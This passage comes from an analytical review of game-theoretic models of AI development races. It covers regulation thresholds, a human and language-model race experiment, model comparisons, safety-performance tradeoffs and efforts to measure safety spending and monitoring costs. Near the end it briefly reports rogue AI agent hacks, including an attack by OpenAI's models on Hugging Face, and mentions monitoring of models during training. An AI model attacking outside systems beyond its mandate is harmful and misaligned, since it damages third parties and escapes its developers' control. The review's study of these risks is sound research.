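If s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, players race unsafely although all would be better off playing safe, so regulation helps. Above 78 percent, players come to play safe without regulation. Below 33 percent, regulation does harm because it delays a prize that is worth the risk. With five players in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent and the lower one stays at 33 percent.

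The claim that regulation can do harm depends on the model counting only the racers' own earnings as welfare. By this standard, society should accept almost a one-in-three chance of disaster to get the prize in two thirds of the time it would otherwise take. This standard may suit a product whose failure hurts only its developer, but not a catastrophe that kills bystanders. The paper reports that its thresholds for short races stay the same if a disaster also hurts the rival, but a safe player facing an unsafe one has already lost the race and so has almost no earnings left for a disaster to destroy.

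When the goal is so distant that income along the way matters more than the prize, the paper finds that players can be too careful and that regulators should encourage risk-taking. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, conditional safety spreads once p exceeds 25 percent, although unsafe pairs earn more until p reaches 50 percent. This result is doubtful because the payoff formula applies no risk to conditionally safe players, even when they copy unsafe moves for almost the whole race. If they bore the same risk as the players they copy, both thresholds would be 50 percent.

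To punish unsafe work only where it does harm, a regulator would need to know s and p in advance, which is hard early in a technology's development. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) suggest letting racers choose whether to pledge safety. A pledge takes effect only if both sides make it, and the rival or an institution then slows down anyone who breaks it. Racers who never pledged may go as fast as they like. In the simulations, this produces more safety in the middle region than punishment alone, without suppressing useful speed where risk is low. The White House Accord is a similar pledge, but it has no penalty for breaking it.

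The regions also depend on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models races in which a few players have many more connections than the rest, which makes unsafe play less common for almost all values of speed and risk.

### The game in the laboratory

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han gave a version of this race to human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players each run a company and choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The round also pays each player an amount that depends on both choices:

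| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Within a round, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. Two players who both choose Unsafe also earn more than two who both choose Safe, so a single round poses no dilemma.

From the fifth round on, each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race averages nine rounds. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, or each player gets 50 if they are tied. Only a player who wins or ties can then suffer a setback, which wipes out all of that player's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

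Over an average race, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 61 each under the 10 percent cap, 27 under the 60 percent cap and 7 under the 90 percent cap. Always choosing Safe is still not an equilibrium, because a rival can play Unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race under the 60 percent cap, that rival has only a 7 percent chance of a setback.

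Domingos and Han looked for equilibria among four strategies: the three from the earlier model and one that opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. Under the two lower caps, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe throughout. Under the 90 percent cap, they are conditionally safe, and so choose Safe throughout. The equilibrium changes because, under the highest cap, a player facing an always unsafe rival earns more by losing the race than by matching the rival. A conditionally safe player stays half a step behind and earns about 17 without risk. Matching the rival from the start would earn 27 under the 60 percent cap but only 7 under the 90 percent cap.

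This benchmark is a simplification. Under the 90 percent cap, a player facing a conditionally safe rival could wait until round five, the first round that might be the last, and then play Unsafe once. This would earn the player about 61 instead of 59, so conditional safety is an equilibrium only because the analysis leaves out such strategies.

### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Those 338 chose Safe 36 percent of the time under the 10 percent cap and 44 percent of the time under each of the other two. The evolutionary model, with players who strongly prefer to copy successful strategies, predicts 1 and 2 percent under the two lower caps, where people were much safer, and 98 percent under the highest, where they were much less safe.

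The researchers registered the comparison between the 60 and 90 percent caps in advance and found no significant difference. The data are consistent with an effect of several percentage points, but not with the predicted 96. The researchers added the 10 percent cap after seeing how people behaved. Players chose Safe less often under it, but about 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent under the 60 percent cap. The difference in Safe choices is no longer significant once the analysis adjusts for the players' characteristics.

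The evolutionary model reproduces the general pattern only with a lot of noise. In the best fit, a player who sees another earning 50 more has just a 62 percent chance of copying them.

The rival's last move mattered much more than the cap. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly twice as high. This fits many earlier experiments on repeated games, in which people often reciprocate. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those ahead more likely to choose it again. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their registered hypotheses had failed,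 so another experiment should test them.

A separate gambling task measured each player's appetite for risk. It did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the human players. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. Most of the seven are small, inexpensive versions of their makers' models. The table shows how often five of the seven chose Safe.

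| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary prediction | 1% | 2% | 98% |
| People | 36% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 42% | 50% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 29% | 37% |

The other two were Claude Sonnet 5, which chose Safe in 78 percent of its first five rounds, and Claude Opus 5, which did so in 67 percent. Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe under the 10 percent cap and almost never did under the 90 percent cap. Its average implies that it almost always chose Safe under the 60 percent cap too. Two players who always choose Unsafe earn more than two who always choose Safe only if the cap is below about 13 percent, so the two copies of Opus 5 did what was best for them jointly. That is easier when both players make decisions in the same way,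 which competing labs can't assume.

Pham and colleagues also sorted the opening five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns. People followed all eleven, while GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns 95 percent of the time and Opus 5 followed only two. Some of this difference is expected, because the human data come from 340 different people, whereas 60 records of one model are more like asking the same person 60 times.

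Players with similar averages can also behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Safe about as often as people did, but in a statistical model built to predict the next choice, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

The version with three to five companies used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, in 180 races with 6,120 decisions. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Safe 84, 73 and 78 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 16, 13 and 16 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as companies were added. A trend would be hard to interpret because adding companies also changed the round payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

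It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Human players had to pass a comprehension test, but Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of only one language model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The models also chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when the instructions described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. A lab's AI agents might therefore play this game however their instructions tell them to.

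### From players to boards and governments

Language models are a poor substitute for the people who run labs. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses language models to study conflict, but warns that such experiments cannot replace experiments on people or surveys of experts.

Ordinary people may be better substitutes for executives than one might expect. In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz describe a review of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens. Only 19 of 162 comparisons showed a significant difference between the two groups' responses. This makes it harder to dismiss the race experiment just because its players were not executives. However, the reviewed experiments concerned politics, and a lack of significant differences does not prove that the groups are alike.

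A bigger problem is that the game differs from the decision a company's board would face. The prize was worth £2, and players decided alone within two minutes, without talking to their rival. They also knew every payoff and could see both companies' progress and accumulated risk. A board has advisers and months to deliberate, but it doesn't know the odds.

Exercises with richer scenarios suggest that people's choices in a race depend on what they believe the payoffs are. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six simulated meetings of US national security officials, held at the research organisation RAND. Participants learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those who worried more about safety were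 willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. They were disagreeing about the payoffs, which players in the laboratory game are shown on the screen. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI futures to stress that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial. They rely on the facilitators' experience rather than a controlled comparison.

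The experiment is therefore most informative about how people behave once they agree on the stakes. Its clearest result is that players copy each other's choices of Safe or Unsafe. This gives some support to agreements such as pacing, which rely on each side responding to what it sees the other do. Evidence of how labs respond to one another in practice would be stronger support.

The laboratory game also leaves out the hazard externality, because a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. If a setback were just as likely but wiped out both players' earnings, a player facing an always unsafe rival under the 90 percent cap would expect about 1.7 from staying half a step behind and 6.8 from matching the rival. That player would no longer have a reason to hold back, much as in Tan's model.

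## Which assumptions produce the conclusions

In the laboratory game, changing who suffers from a setback was enough to remove a lagging player's reason for caution. Single assumptions like this also explain most disagreements among the models.

| Model | Who chooses | What is scarce | Where the risk comes from | What winning is worth | Can players react? | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
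| Armstrong and colleagues | Labs | Performance, which precautions reduce | The winner's missing precautions | 1, against 1 − enmity if a rival wins | No | More labs and more enmity usually raise the risk |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | Performance | The winner's missing precautions, or both sides' | As above | No | Races that small leads decide are usually more dangerous |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two states | Knowledge | Deploying a technology before mastering it | Avoiding a loss equal to enmity | Yes | Bitter rivals gamble when they fall behind |
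| Jensen and colleagues | Labs | Compute | Every lab, or only the winner | 1, against 0 for losing | No | Dearer compute helps only if performance makes safety hard enough |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Firms | A pool of resources | AGI built with too little safety work | A large prize for being first | No | More firms raise the risk |
| Polborn | Rivals | Performance | The least careful player | A prize, against a loss for everyone | No | Risk is highest with two rivals |
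| Tan | Two states | Time for safety research | Whichever AI comes first | Almost everything | Only by deploying first | The size of a shared disaster does not delay deployment |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two labs | Time for safety to catch up | A frontier above the safety threshold | Higher profits while ahead | Yes | A high enough hazard sustains pacing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Two firms | Time before disaster | Each advance of the frontier | Higher profits while ahead | Yes, but nobody can restart | Firms that see each other stop do stop |
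| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Performance | The winner's AI, if it raced | W more than a rival's safe win | No | Self-interest can favour a mutual pause |
| Gan | Labs | Compute | Every lab's systems | Three times the business a lab keeps anyway | No | A common limit on speed does far more than one lab's restraint |
| *To regulate or not* | Players who imitate | Time, since safe work is slower | Each player's own unsafe work | A prize for finishing first | By copying | Regulation helps only in a middle range of risk |
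| Jones | A society | Income | One possible extinction | No race | No rivals | Large spending pays if money buys enough safety |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | A society | Consumption | The level and speed of technology | No race | No rivals | Faster growth in all technologies can lower the total risk |

### Whether openness helps

Openness can make labs more reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each lab chooses only once, but it supports restraint in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each lab can keep holding back as long as it sees its rival doing the same.

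The effect also depends on what the news is about. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states compete less when they discover a wide gap in capability and more when they discover a narrow one. News about capability can therefore help or harm even when nobody can react to it.

Reporting a hazard can also raise the risk of an accident. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), two firms face a single industry-wide accident, and one of them can report a hazard. The report lowers the accident risk, but the rival may respond by speeding up, which raises it by more. If the report removes 2 percentage points of risk and a faster rival adds 5, reporting raises the risk on average once the rival is more than 40 percent likely to speed up. A subsidy for reporting leads to more warnings but also causes rivals to speed up more often, so too large a subsidy does harm. A rule that sends hazard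 reports to a regulator instead of to competitors might avoid this, though competitors would then not learn about a hazard they may share.

### Whether more labs raise the risk

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more firms raise the risk. Polborn finds that beyond two rivals, more firms lower it, because he assumes that a losing player can still cause the catastrophe.

A less visible assumption in Gan's model is that adding a lab leaves the industry's total hazard at any given speed unchanged, which makes each lab's own systems less dangerous. Each lab's speed then matters less to its own survival, so it goes faster. Gan also tries the alternative, in which each new lab brings as much hazard as each existing one. In his example, labs then slow down once there are more than three of them, because each lab's chance of the prize shrinks relative to the business it would keep anyway.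 Total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five he tests, because there are more sources of danger.

A single lab isn't always the safest arrangement either. In the earlier example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two labs can keep each other to a slower pace once the hazard reaches 5 percent a year. A lone lab would gain twice as much from going at full speed, because it would lose nothing to a rival's progress. The same formulas imply that it would hold back only above a hazard of 10 percent a year.

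The two labs hold back because if either one speeds up, the other threatens to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped can never restart, so it cannot threaten to race, and competition always pushes the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would. Anyone who favours merging labs for safety is implicitly assuming that the remaining lab would have enough reason to be careful on its own.

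### Whether more compute raises the risk

The conclusion depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance increases in Jensen and colleagues' model, and on the number of firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

In Gan's model, doubling every lab's chips at the start of the takeoff would usually change nothing. The model makes the simplifying assumptions that safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, and that labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Each lab would therefore halve its research share and reach every level of capability on the same date as before, at the same risk. Only labs already at the maximum research share would speed up. Because the result depends on these two simplifications, governments should not treat it as evidence that chip controls are pointless.

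The effect of patience also depends on the model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, patience generally favours pacing, because patient labs give more weight to the higher hazards that come later in a race. In the extended minimal race, labs weigh resources against a discount rate and only the ratio of the two matters, so greater patience has the same effect as greater resources. With five labs, it raises the risk.

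### Whether rivals match restraint

When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for it to slow down too. But if the rival was one of many, extra speed now also improves its chances by more than before, which is a reason to speed up. Under Gan's condition, when one of N labs slows down slightly, the first effect is larger and rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that a losing lab keeps.

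With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down at least a little. The threshold is three times the retained business with three labs and fifteen times with five. Two-player models therefore tend to make leading by example look more effective than it would be in a crowded market where losers still do well.

Tan's race and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reach different conclusions about restraint because they assume different behavior from the rival. To choose between the two, a lab's managers would need evidence about their actual competitors.

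*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When technological leadership is very valuable, the deal prevents a race only if the capability gap is intermediate. If the two are too close, the leader has no incentive to share.

### Whether better safety methods lower the risk

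Competitors in all three models can use added safety to go faster or deploy sooner. Doing so cancels some or all of the gain in the minimal race and in Gan's model, and can more than cancel it in Stafford and colleagues' model.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress makes restraint easier because it lets careful labs go faster. It also makes racing less dangerous, but this effect is smaller under the model's assumptions about the hazard. The result may therefore not apply to a safeguard that only makes reckless labs less dangerous.

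### What survives a change of model

In nearly every race model, labs that choose separately go at least as fast as they would under a rule that maximised their joint payoff. The main exception is *AI Safety and Competition*, in which firms may wait to learn from a rival's deployment. A joint-payoff rule would almost by definition leave labs no worse off as a group, so the finding that it would usually slow them down is more informative.

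Enmity also never makes a race safer in any of the models with a single prize. That result is less certain when labs earn continuing profits. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the more a rival's progress hurts a lab, the less the two labs gain from racing together. If that harm rises from 10 to 15 percent a year in the example above, the hazard needed for pacing falls from 5 to 2.5 percent.

Some of the best-known conclusions each come from a single model. Tan's race is the only model in which the size of the disaster does not affect the decision. Gan's is the only one in which publishing all capability research immediately works as well as a common speed limit. The price condition for compute appears only in the model by Jensen and colleagues. A policy based on one of these conclusions needs independent evidence that the model's distinctive assumption is true.

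Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share the assumption that produces the conclusion. Gibbard and Varian test robustness by checking whether a conclusion holds under different caricatures of the same feature, but most of the race models use the same caricature of safety.

### Safety as a cost

Roussel and colleagues state the shared premise as "Safety acts as a tax on capability", and Tan likewise refers to an "alignment tax". The minimal race model shows how much the conclusions depend on this premise.

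Suppose that a unit of safety spending also buys c units of competitive performance, perhaps because customers prefer a reliable model. A lab that puts x into speed and 1 − x into safety then has performance

p = x + c(1 − x)

With q for its rival's performance, its payoff is p/(p + q) × (1 − x). Moving a unit of resources from safety to speed now adds only 1 − c units of performance, so the best choice satisfies

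(1 − c)/p − (1 − c)/(p + q) = 1/(1 − x)

In equilibrium q equals p, and the left side becomes (1 − c)/(2p). Substituting for p and solving gives

x = (1 − 3c)/(3(1 − c))

The table shows the share each lab spends on speed, which is also the risk of disaster. In the last column, the contest depends on the size of the lead and has a sensitivity of 10.

| Performance from a unit of safety, c | Two labs | Five labs | Two labs, sensitive contest |
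|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 38% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 31% | 75% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 17% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the prize and the rivalry unchanged, raising c to 0.2 halves the risk with two labs. Once c reaches 1/3, both labs put everything into safety, even though a unit spent on speed still adds up to three times as much performance as a unit spent on safety. The trade-off between safety and performance is therefore an assumption of the original race, not a result. The harm from extra labs also depends on this assumption, because under the original contest rule the number of labs makes no difference once c reaches 0.5.

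However, labs can still offset safety gains by spending more on speed. At c = 0.2, a breakthrough that halves the danger at every speed leads two labs to triple their spending on speed, from one sixth to one half, and the risk rises from 17 to 25 percent.

Real safety work probably covers a wide range of values of c. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example at each end. Making AI agents explain their reasoning in human-readable form might slow them down, but models that reason step by step in text before answering perform better and are easier to oversee. Jensen and colleagues add that people are unlikely to buy a driverless car unless it is both capable and safe. But they distinguish investment from use, because a company may improve safety and performance together and still have to decide whether to let the car leave the motorway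 for city streets, where it is more useful and more dangerous.

The effect of regulation also depends on whether safety and performance support each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a firm that adapts it. If investing in safety makes performance cheaper to achieve, and a rule binds both companies, both invest in both goals and exceed the safety requirement. If investing in one goal makes the other more expensive, one company may work on safety and the other on performance.

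Customers can create a similar link. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that buy access to a model bear costs when it is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among these buyers generally raises safety investment. This doesn't contradict the race models, which are about competition among developers. The result also requires buyers to care about safety. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, only 2 percent of its customers paid for them.

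Allan Dafoe, who helped to develop the safety-performance tradeoff model, responds to such examples by suggesting that "safety" refer only to the part of safety that is not already an input to performance. By that definition c is zero, and the disagreement becomes one about how much safety work is left over. Stopping a model from inventing facts makes it a better product, but a safeguard against a takeover that no customer expects may earn its developer nothing. The race models are mainly about safeguards of the latter kind.

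### The slope of the contest

Dafoe describes competitive pressure as the slope of a competitor's chance of winning as its investment in winning rises and its rival's stays the same. The slope is flat in a lottery, or when one side is so far ahead or behind that effort makes little difference. It can be steep when the two are level. Contest sensitivity sets its overall steepness. Under the rule that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, a competitor with a 90 percent chance of winning gains about a third as much from a small increase in performance as one with an even chance.

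The last column of the table combines the slope with the cost of safety. With two labs and a contest sensitivity of m, the chance of a safe outcome is 2/(m(1 − c)), up to a maximum of 1. Only the product m(1 − c) matters, so a sensitivity of 10 with c at 0.7 gives the same outcome as 3 with c at zero. Policymakers can therefore reduce the pressure by making small leads less decisive or by making safety more beneficial to labs, and success at one makes the other less urgent.

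Dafoe argues that racers can take excessive risks even when each endangers only itself. He compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. His argument answers the objection that competition is harmful only because an unsafe AI endangers outsiders (the hazard externality). The minimal race supports his answer. A lab's disaster does not harm its rival there, since a rival that has lost would get nothing anyway, yet two labs still run a one-in-three risk of disaster. The objection is stronger as a claim about policy, because governments have less reason to intervene when competitors endanger only themselves.

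A large lead reduces the pressure on the leader to cut safety, but its benefits depend on what the laggard can do. In the draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) finds that a leader may be far enough ahead to choose the socially best level of safety and still win. But the laggard may still gamble, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, so widening the lead is safer when the laggard has nothing dangerous to deploy.

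### What almost every model leaves out

The models treat each lab as a single decision-maker, but real labs contain people who disagree about speed. Tan mentions that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling highly capable AI, after the team's two leaders resigned in 2024. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites a 2026 statement in favour of pacing by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. If talented people prefer to work for careful labs, safety spending helps a lab recruit them, which raises c. If those people leave and the ones who most want speed stay, a lab may move faster than its original management intended.

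In most of the models, labs also know exactly how dangerous their systems are. Some of Jensen and colleagues' labs disagree about how hard safety is, but they still know each other's beliefs perfectly. If labs could misjudge the danger, that would add a risk unrelated to racing. For example, if five labs each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors were independent, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one lab deployed it. Tan links his result to this problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. The curse is another reason to expect risk to rise with the number of labs, even in models where rivalry alone would not have that effect.

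Finally, nearly all the models contain one kind of catastrophe, usually an accident with a misaligned AI. RAND's two-player model covers more dangers, including new weapons in the hands of non-experts and instability between great powers, but its players still weigh them together against the advantage of being first. A policy can reduce one danger while increasing another. Publishing all capability research might ease a race between labs but help people who want to build weapons, and merging labs might reduce accidents but give one company enormous power. A model with a single probability of disaster cannot represent these tradeoffs, so its conclusions about openness or mergers apply only to the danger its designer included.

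## Which quantities could be measured

Much of the disagreement between models comes from guessed numbers. Researchers could estimate some of these from existing data, and labs could supply others from their own records. A few will probably remain matters of judgment however much labs disclose.

### How much labs spend on safety

The safety share should be the easiest quantity to measure, since any lab could calculate it from its own accounts. Outsiders have much less information. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs, with no category for safety. It could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs, so the $2.9 billion given earlier for staff includes both.

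The best compute figure is Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute for one week in July, but a single large training run could make that week unrepresentative. Converting shares into amounts is even harder. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) and Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, but it doesn't know how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their frontier labs.

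*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Because that number is so small, it depends heavily on what counts as safety work. For example, Anthropic has moved about 150 product engineers onto security work since April, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), and including or excluding them would change the count considerably.

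Publications are another proxy. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the titles of labs' research outputs into safety, capabilities and other. It warns against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because an entry in an index of papers is not equivalent to a post on a company's website. Secrecy also skews the measure, since a lab that doesn't publish its capabilities research will seem to devote more of its research to safety than it does.

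Labs can define their safety work very broadly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, and he includes informing the public and advocating regulation in those efforts. It can also be unclear whether monitoring counts as safety. Suppose a lab spends 6 of every 100 units of research compute on safety, then adds a monitoring system that uses another 10. The safety share rises to 14.5 percent if monitoring counts as safety, but falls to about 5.5 percent if it counts as an ordinary cost of research.

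A useful study would apply one definition of safety work to a full year of compute logs and payroll records at every lab, and list separately any work that serves both safety and performance. The White House Accord's auditors could do this if they had access to those records.

### How far apart the labs are

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei runs one of the labs, so an independent measure of these gaps would be better.

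*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) combines the benchmark results of many models into one capability score, whose unit is one standard deviation across the models on sale. The average capability of the models that customers paid for rose by roughly one unit a year, so a gap of 0.25 units corresponds to about three months of progress.

Each model's score has a typical error of 0.11. If the errors are independent, the gap between two models has a typical error of 0.16, or almost two months, and the 95 percent range is nearly four months either way. Practitioners can use such an index to detect a lead of a year, but often can't use it to tell which of two American labs is ahead.

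Public indices also miss models that labs have not released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) said that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. To measure the real lead, an outside evaluator would have to run the same tests on every lab's best internal model, perhaps every month. It could report the results only to a regulator, since news of a narrow gap can make a race worse.

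### How customers respond to a better model

Today, the closest observable proxy for contest sensitivity is how customers move when a better model appears. Zhang and colleagues followed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and kept about 4 percent after a year. Newer models from rival labs took about four fifths of the lost share.

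In the main estimate, an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share by about fifteen. At the measured pace of progress, that advantage equals a lead of about a year, which implies a contest sensitivity of about 0.23 per month, three times the value Gan assumed. The sensitivity is about 0.26 per month for programming but only 0.05 for trivia.

If 0.23 is put into Gan's model, the prize would have to be about a sixth of the industry's value, instead of half, to keep his calibration intact. With three labs and a prize that small, his condition implies that rivals speed up slightly when one lab slows down a little.

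But a month's sales differ from the prize in Gan's model, which a lab wins once and keeps. OpenRouter's buyers can also switch models unusually easily, and its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a lab's own app. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single model loses 96 percent of its value a year, while the capability a developer carries forward into new models loses 40 to 50 percent. Even so, the market was growing so fast that the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less on the platform than it had near its launch. A lab can fall behind and remain a good business, so it has less to fear from losing than the market shares suggest.

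The obvious way to estimate contest sensitivity is to compare a model's share before and after a rival's release. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) made a similar comparison for three releases in early 2025, but he measured total use, which can hold steady while a model's share of a growing market falls. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor, while two of Google's Gemini models gained users without obvious losses for other models. Fradkin also found that popular applications use several models at once, which weakens the contest between models.

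He says such comparisons assume that nothing else of similar importance happened at the time and that the release did not itself draw customers to or from the marketplace. The first assumption rarely holds now. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model faces a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks. Its revenue share fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after such a release, and by 21 percent in the few periods without one. They therefore inferred the cause of the decline by looking at which models gained share. They attribute four fifths of the decline to newer rivals, but a different baseline reduces that to about half.

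Comparisons between models can mislead too. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, reports that a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Zhang and colleagues, who compare models of similar capability, estimate about 7 percent. Comparing models without accounting for capability hides much of the effect of price because better models tend to cost more.

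### Two interruptions at Anthropic

A sudden change in what one lab can sell would be better evidence, because it forces customers to reveal their second choice. The US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, and they returned on 1 July. If Anthropic's best remaining model was 0.3 standard deviations weaker, Zhang and colleagues' estimate predicts that the odds of a buyer choosing it over a given rival would eventually fall by 56 percent. Researchers could compare that prediction with actual sales.

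The test would be weak, though. The interruption lasted 19 days, and customers who expected the models back may have waited instead of rewriting their software. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 only on 9 June, so there was hardly any sales history for comparison. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so customers' main alternative may have been restricted too. OpenRouter's weekly sales by model cover June, but Zhang and colleagues have no application rankings from mid-May to mid-September, which makes it hard to tell who switched.

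The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is even less informative about customers. Anthropic revealed on 7 April that the model could find security flaws undetected for almost two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*), and gave access only to selected organisations. Ordinary customers lost nothing they had been using, and any who stayed with Anthropic may have done so because the announcement led them to expect something better later. Anthropic also began moving engineers to security that month, and the Trump administration took on a new role as gatekeeper for the industry.

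Labs and large corporate customers hold better data. A study could combine contract renewals at several labs with records of unplanned outages, which are short but unrelated to a rival's progress. Even a perfect study of today's customers would not show how much more it is worth to be first to build AI that outperforms top experts.

### What safety methods cost

The clearest recent figure comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which describes the company's new system for monitoring models during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that the system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitors. This figure varies a lot between tasks, and it is not a share of the company's total compute.

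Even if all of a lab's research were monitored, the overhead would use only one sixth of its research compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would slow by about 9 percent. In most of the models here, that would not be a large sacrifice.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts estimated the compute for investigating the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, an AI company, cost between $4 million and $15 million. Compute is only part of the cost, since OpenAI says tighter security also required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

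The effect of waiting is harder to measure. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. A lab that trains such a model every three months would do that research with an older model than it had available about 15 percent of the time. How much this slows progress depends on how much better the new model is at research. Customers may also object. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to slow down had worried some of their startup customers.

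A lab can test an individual safety method fairly simply by training or running the same model with and without it, then reporting the difference in compute, delay and capability. If a safeguard lowers capability by 0.05 standard deviations, the lab loses a little over half a month of progress and, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, about 13 percent of its odds against a given rival on OpenRouter. These figures don't account for customers who prefer the safer model, so the study should measure sales too. Researchers can do much of this on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but only the labs can test their most capable systems.

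### How much safety the work buys

The safety yield is the hardest quantity to measure, because nobody can observe how much a year of research lowers the risk of an event that has never happened. Informed people disagree widely about it. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". The AI Futures Project's reply, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), argues that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

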